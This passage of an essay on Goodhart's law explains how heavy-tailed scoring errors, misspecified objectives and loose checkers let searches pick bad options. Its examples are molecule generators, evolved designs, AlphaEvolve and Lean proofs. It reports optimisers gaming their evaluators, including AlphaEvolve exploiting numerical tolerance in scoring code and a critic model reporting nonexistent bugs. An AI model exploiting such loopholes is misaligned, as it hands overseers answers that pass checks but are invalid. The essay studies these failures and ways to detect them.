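A designer who knew the size of the errors could correct for them by multiplying each score by the share that reflects real value, and would then choose the familiar plan. If all the plans had equally large errors, the correction would lower the designer's expectations without changing which plan won. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that estimating the value of a selected winner and limiting regret about the choice call for different methods. With a new kind of solution, though, the designer may have no record of past errors from which to estimate their size.

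### When very large errors are common

In the example, the winner's value kept rising with more search because large errors were rare. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the winner is usually an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. It has a peak in the middle like the normal distribution, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no average. If the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution and the values are still normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will typically score several hundred. Its true value will average less than 0.01, which is hardly better than picking a plan at random.

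*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It considers only options that score above a threshold, and raises that threshold without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail compared with the values, the average true value of the remaining options falls back to what it was before any selection. If the errors have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

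*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether a higher score still tends to mean a better option among those that already score well. Suppose the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation stays positive until selection is narrowed to roughly the top one in 50 billion, by the paper's formula. With power-law errors, which have heavy tails, it can turn negative among the top options. For heavy tails at this correlation, the paper's rule of thumb is to be no more selective than the top 14%. Safely choosing from the top 1% would require an initial correlation of 0.99995.

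A designer who tests an objective on ordinary options could therefore find a correlation of 0.99 in either case and not know how much search the objective can withstand. Kwa and colleagues checked two open-source reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. This is reassuring about those models, but they were small, and systems that search for new solutions may use very different objectives.

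The proofs that selection keeps helping also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. The worst plans may be the easiest to overrate, for instance if an evaluator gives full marks to a kind of failure they have never seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the size of the errors' tail depends on the true value in this way, the harm from maximising the score can be unlimited. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives another example, in which maximising the score minimises the true value.

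### More candidates or a closer look

Designers have to choose between judging many candidates roughly and judging a few well. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, studies this choice with a model of dating. A person can either meet a few people and choose the most compatible one, or let an AI system compare imperfect digital copies of everyone involved. Liang says the same model applies to a family that can either visit a few houses or describe its ideal home to an AI system that assesses thousands.

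In the model, each candidate has k attributes and is a random point in a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. The person's ideal is at the centre, so candidates closer to the centre are better matches. Someone who meets a candidate learns the true distance. The AI system sees the ideal and the candidate with random noise of variance σ² added to every attribute, and picks the candidate that appears closest to the ideal.

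Liang simulated a search of 10,000 candidates with σ² at 0.05 and compared it with meeting two people.

| Attributes | Average distance, one random candidate | Average distance, better of two meetings | Average distance, AI search of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3346 | 0.0551 |
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.8675 | 0.3664 |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 0.9709 | 0.9126 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
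| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 |

The AI search easily beats meeting two people when there are few attributes, but does worse when there are 150 or more. Liang proves that with enough attributes, meeting two people is better than an AI search of any number of candidates.

The AI search fails because noise accumulates. With 150 attributes, the combined noise in a comparison has a typical length of √(2 × 0.05 × 150), or about 3.9, while no candidate is more than 1 away from the ideal. Nearly all the candidates are also close to the edge of the ball, so the system has little difference between them to detect.

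At 150 attributes the two methods differ by only 0.0001, and both are barely better than picking someone at random. The result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a huge search than for relying on two meetings. It also assumes that every attribute matters equally and that none predicts another. The top rows of the table apply to a flat-hunter who cares mainly about rent, commute and noise, and there searching thousands of flats works very well.

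Accuracy helps more than extra candidates in this model. There is a limit to how close a larger pool can bring the match to the ideal, but the distance to the best match shrinks to zero as the noise does. Liang also assumes that people judge perfectly when they meet a candidate. That is reasonable for deciding whose company you enjoy but much less so for judging a molecule, because an experienced chemist can study its structure and still not know whether it damages the liver.

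The model also qualifies the earlier example in which unfamiliar plans won. When Liang divides the candidates into two groups that differ only in how accurately the system represents them, the closest match to a known ideal comes from the better-represented group more than half the time. Noise can easily push a few candidates above a high score, but it rarely moves one onto a particular point. So a system that picks the highest score will favour options it represents poorly, while one that picks the closest match will tend to overlook them.

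### Molecules that nobody can make

Chemists have several years of experience with systems that propose thousands of new options. A molecule generator proposes chemical structures, and a program scores them for properties such as how tightly they should bind to a protein. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019), a review of the early systems, describes one that produced many molecules with unrealistically large rings of carbon atoms. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* warns that the usual scores often leave out relevant parts of drug design, and that the usual performance measures miss some failures.

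Gao and Coley tested what happens when objectives for designing molecules leave out whether a chemist could make them. They ran three algorithms that generate molecules on 14 such objectives, which combined several desirable properties. They then gave the 100 best-scoring molecules from each search to ASKCOS, a program that looks for a series of reactions leading from ingredients that can be bought to the finished compound. On the harder objectives, ASKCOS found a route for only 30.2% of the molecules.

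Optimisation seems to be much of the reason the molecules were hard to make. ASKCOS found synthesis routes for 68.3% of a sample from ChEMBL, the database that supplied the training molecules. When generators imitated their training data, with no objective to maximise, their molecules were about as easy to make as the originals. Molecules in the database tended to be easy to make as well as having the other desired properties, and that ease was lost when the algorithms optimised hard for the other properties.

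Gao and Coley then multiplied each objective by a simple score for how easy a molecule looks to make. A molecule that scores 0.9 on the original objective and 0.3 for ease now gets 0.27, so it ranks below one that scores 0.7 and 0.9, which gets 0.63. The share of molecules with a route rose to 80.2%. The best candidate's score on the original objective fell, on some tasks by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a high-scoring molecule is no use if nobody can make it.

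*Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation*, a 2021 preprint, examines another failure, in which molecules score highly on the model that guides the search but poorly on other models trained on similar data. It attributes this failure to the predictive models rather than the search. If that is right, better models would allow more search, but designers would still need to find their models' errors before a search exploits them.

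The problem persists in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), which tested a generator whose only objective was a docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. The generator matched the best scores of rival systems with a fortieth of the computation, but it did so with greasy molecules that would dissolve poorly and stick to many proteins.

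Some developers now use fuller objectives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that combines scores for docking, general resemblance to drugs, the number of hydrogen-bond donors, and whether a program can find a way to make the molecule. The reward is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. A molecule with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 1 and 0 gets 0, whereas an average would give it 0.675. Multiplying the scores works like a constraint, because a high docking score cannot make up for the program's failure to find a way to make the molecule. The reward still has no separate term for toxicity.

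Other developers handle synthesizability outside the objective. *DBMol* (2026) presents a generator with an optional last step that swaps each molecule for a similar one that known reactions can produce. *Efficient and Programmable Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2025) has the system write a recipe instead of a structure, so every proposal comes with a way to make it under a fixed set of reaction rules. This solves the problem for known chemistry but excludes any molecule that would need a new kind of reaction.

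### Filters that reject good answers

The repairs rely on proxies too. *Controllable 3D Molecular Generation for Structure-Based Drug Design* (2025) reports that models that did well on a common score for ease of synthesis had a success rate below 50% when a program tried to plan the reactions needed to make their molecules.

*HEDGEHOG* (Ryabchenko, Gurevich and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 generators with a longer series of checks. Each generator tried 1,000 times to design a molecule that binds KRAS G12D, a mutated protein involved in cancer, and repeated this three times. The molecules then had to pass six stages, including tests for unstable or reactive parts, a search for a way to make them, and simulations of how they fit the protein.

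The best generator averaged 127 survivors per 1,000 attempts, and two had none. The researchers compared survival with standard measures of quality, such as novelty and diversity, across 14 of the generators and found no significant association, so a developer who looked only at those measures would have had little idea which generator was useful. Two generators produced more than 890 distinct, valid molecules per run but averaged fewer than one survivor.

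Ryabchenko and colleagues also ran the checks on 126 known KRAS compounds set aside for testing, and only two passed. Most of the others failed because the program found no way to make them, although chemists had evidently made them already. When the researchers allowed longer searches on the full set of 629 compounds, the program found complete synthesis routes for 230 of them, up from 8. An easier version of the checks, which left out the search for a route, rejected more than half of 673 approved oral drugs.

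By this measure, the best generator's proposals were about eight times as likely to pass as compounds that chemists had already studied for the same protein. The proposals may be better in some respects, but it is at least as likely that they resemble the kind of molecule the filters pass, since every stage is a calculation and nobody made the molecules. Adding criteria to an objective can screen out bad novel solutions, but criteria based on ordinary molecules will also screen out good ones that look unusual.

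### Loopholes in simulators and scoring programs

Engineers who evolve designs by computer have run into the same difficulty since the 1990s. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps those with the best scores and repeats the process. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move across the ground, some grew tall and fell over, which covered distance quickly without any walking. He warned that evolution would exploit any bug in the simulated physics that gave the creatures free energy.

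Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the equipment that stops aircraft as they land. The objective penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some of the evolved controllers applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number and recorded it as zero. They got perfect scores for a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft. Penalising force was right, but the simulator could measure it correctly only within the range that sensible designs would produce.

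Testing designs in the real world avoids simulation errors, but the objective can still omit a requirement. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved physical circuits to produce a regular signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. It met the objective because nobody had thought to specify that the circuit should generate the signal itself, but it would have failed away from that laboratory bench.

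AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to evolve programs. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work requires. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that, according to Google, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

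These successes had objectives that a computer could check quickly. For the matrices, the objective was a correct answer with as few multiplications as possible. It left out the number of additions and how rounding errors build up, which both affect whether the method is practical. For the scheduling rule, engineers also cared whether they could read and debug the result, so a short program suited them better than a neural network.

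A group that included the mathematician Terence Tao later tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems. It matched or improved on many known results, but it also exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as its tolerance for small numerical errors. The mathematicians could recognise these answers as invalid and write a stricter check because they knew exactly what a valid answer was.

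### What a proof checker leaves out

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a complete objective. A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proposed proof, both written in a precise language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People who want a theorem proved care almost entirely about whether the proof is valid, which is what the checker tests.

The selection effect then largely disappears. If the errors in the earlier formula have a standard deviation of zero, the score consists entirely of value, however many candidates the system tries. A system can generate a million strange proofs and submit the one that passes, even if nobody has seen a similar argument before. Designers can therefore optimise much more heavily here than would be safe with a docking score.

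The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Someone who forgets this might ask for a proof that a − b + b always equals a, and receive a valid proof that it doesn't. Assumptions that contradict one another are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. A system searching for the easiest proof has an incentive to use such mistakes.

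The checker also doesn't assess whether a result matters. It accepts trivial facts as well as deep ones, and million-line proofs as well as proofs that teach mathematicians a new technique. People still have to judge these qualities themselves, but they can do so knowing that the proof is correct. A chemist, by contrast, has to judge both whether a proposed drug works and whether it matters.

### Showing people the proposal

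Outside mathematics, a designer can show people concrete proposals, ask what is wrong with them, revise the objective and search again. People recognise many attributes they fail to list, so a proposal can reveal preferences that an interview missed. For example, a woman looking for a flat may see a room above her office and realise that she values the walk home.

Carefully evaluating a few of the top-scoring plans can also recover much of the value lost to the selection effect. In the example with 1,000 plans, the top-scoring plan was worth about 2.3. If experts instead determine the true value of each of the ten highest-scoring plans, the best of the ten is worth about 3.0 on average, close to the 3.2 of the best plan in the whole set.

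This works only if the second judgement doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the experts miss the same attribute as the scoring program, they will approve the same bad plan with more confidence. DBMol optimised molecules against one program that predicts molecular structures and checked them with another. The second program can reveal weaknesses peculiar to the first, but not errors that both have learned from similar data.

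Rival options help evaluators who have nothing to compare a solution with, provided the evaluators look at those options. In a simulated engineering task, Müller and Pohl (2024), *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions*, had people choose a part for turning over chocolate bars in a wrapping machine. Participants could adapt the existing part or replace it with a new kind, and could check whether each met the requirements. They checked the new part least often when the existing one worked without problems. Most of the exceptions came from a few people who went straight to the new part.

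Comparing a novel proposal with a familiar one may not be enough, because people may stop looking once they find something adequate. If all the options come from the same system, they may also share a flaw that comparing them won't reveal, so the set should include an established option or the option of doing nothing.

AI systems can also point out flaws that an evaluator would miss. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by other models. It caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false reports than the model did by itself.

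In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, participants judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They were more accurate when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when a single system advised them. This supports giving evaluators a case against each proposal as well as a case for it.

In both experiments, the researchers could check the judgements against correct answers. Reviewers could confirm a bug by running the code, and scientists had already studied the claims about COVID-19. Neither experiment shows that a critic will notice a kind of harm nobody has described. A critic trained on people's ratings may also learn to raise objections that sound good, which would add another proxy objective to the one it was supposed to check.

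Designers can test a revised objective by running it on solutions already known to be good, as Ryabchenko and colleagues did with approved drugs. If the objective rejects half of them, the latest criterion is probably too strict or measures the wrong thing. Designers can also run the objective on known failures to check whether it accepts bad solutions. For example, an objective for new drugs should give a low score to drugs that companies withdrew for harming patients, even if the harm took years to appear.

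Some attributes of a proposal become visible only when people try it. Critiquing a molecule's structure can't replace making a small amount and testing it, first on cells and later on a few volunteers. Each stage lets people find new objections while they can still stop. A plan to reorganise a power grid or a national pension system is harder to try on a small scale, so its designers may have to judge it mostly from descriptions.
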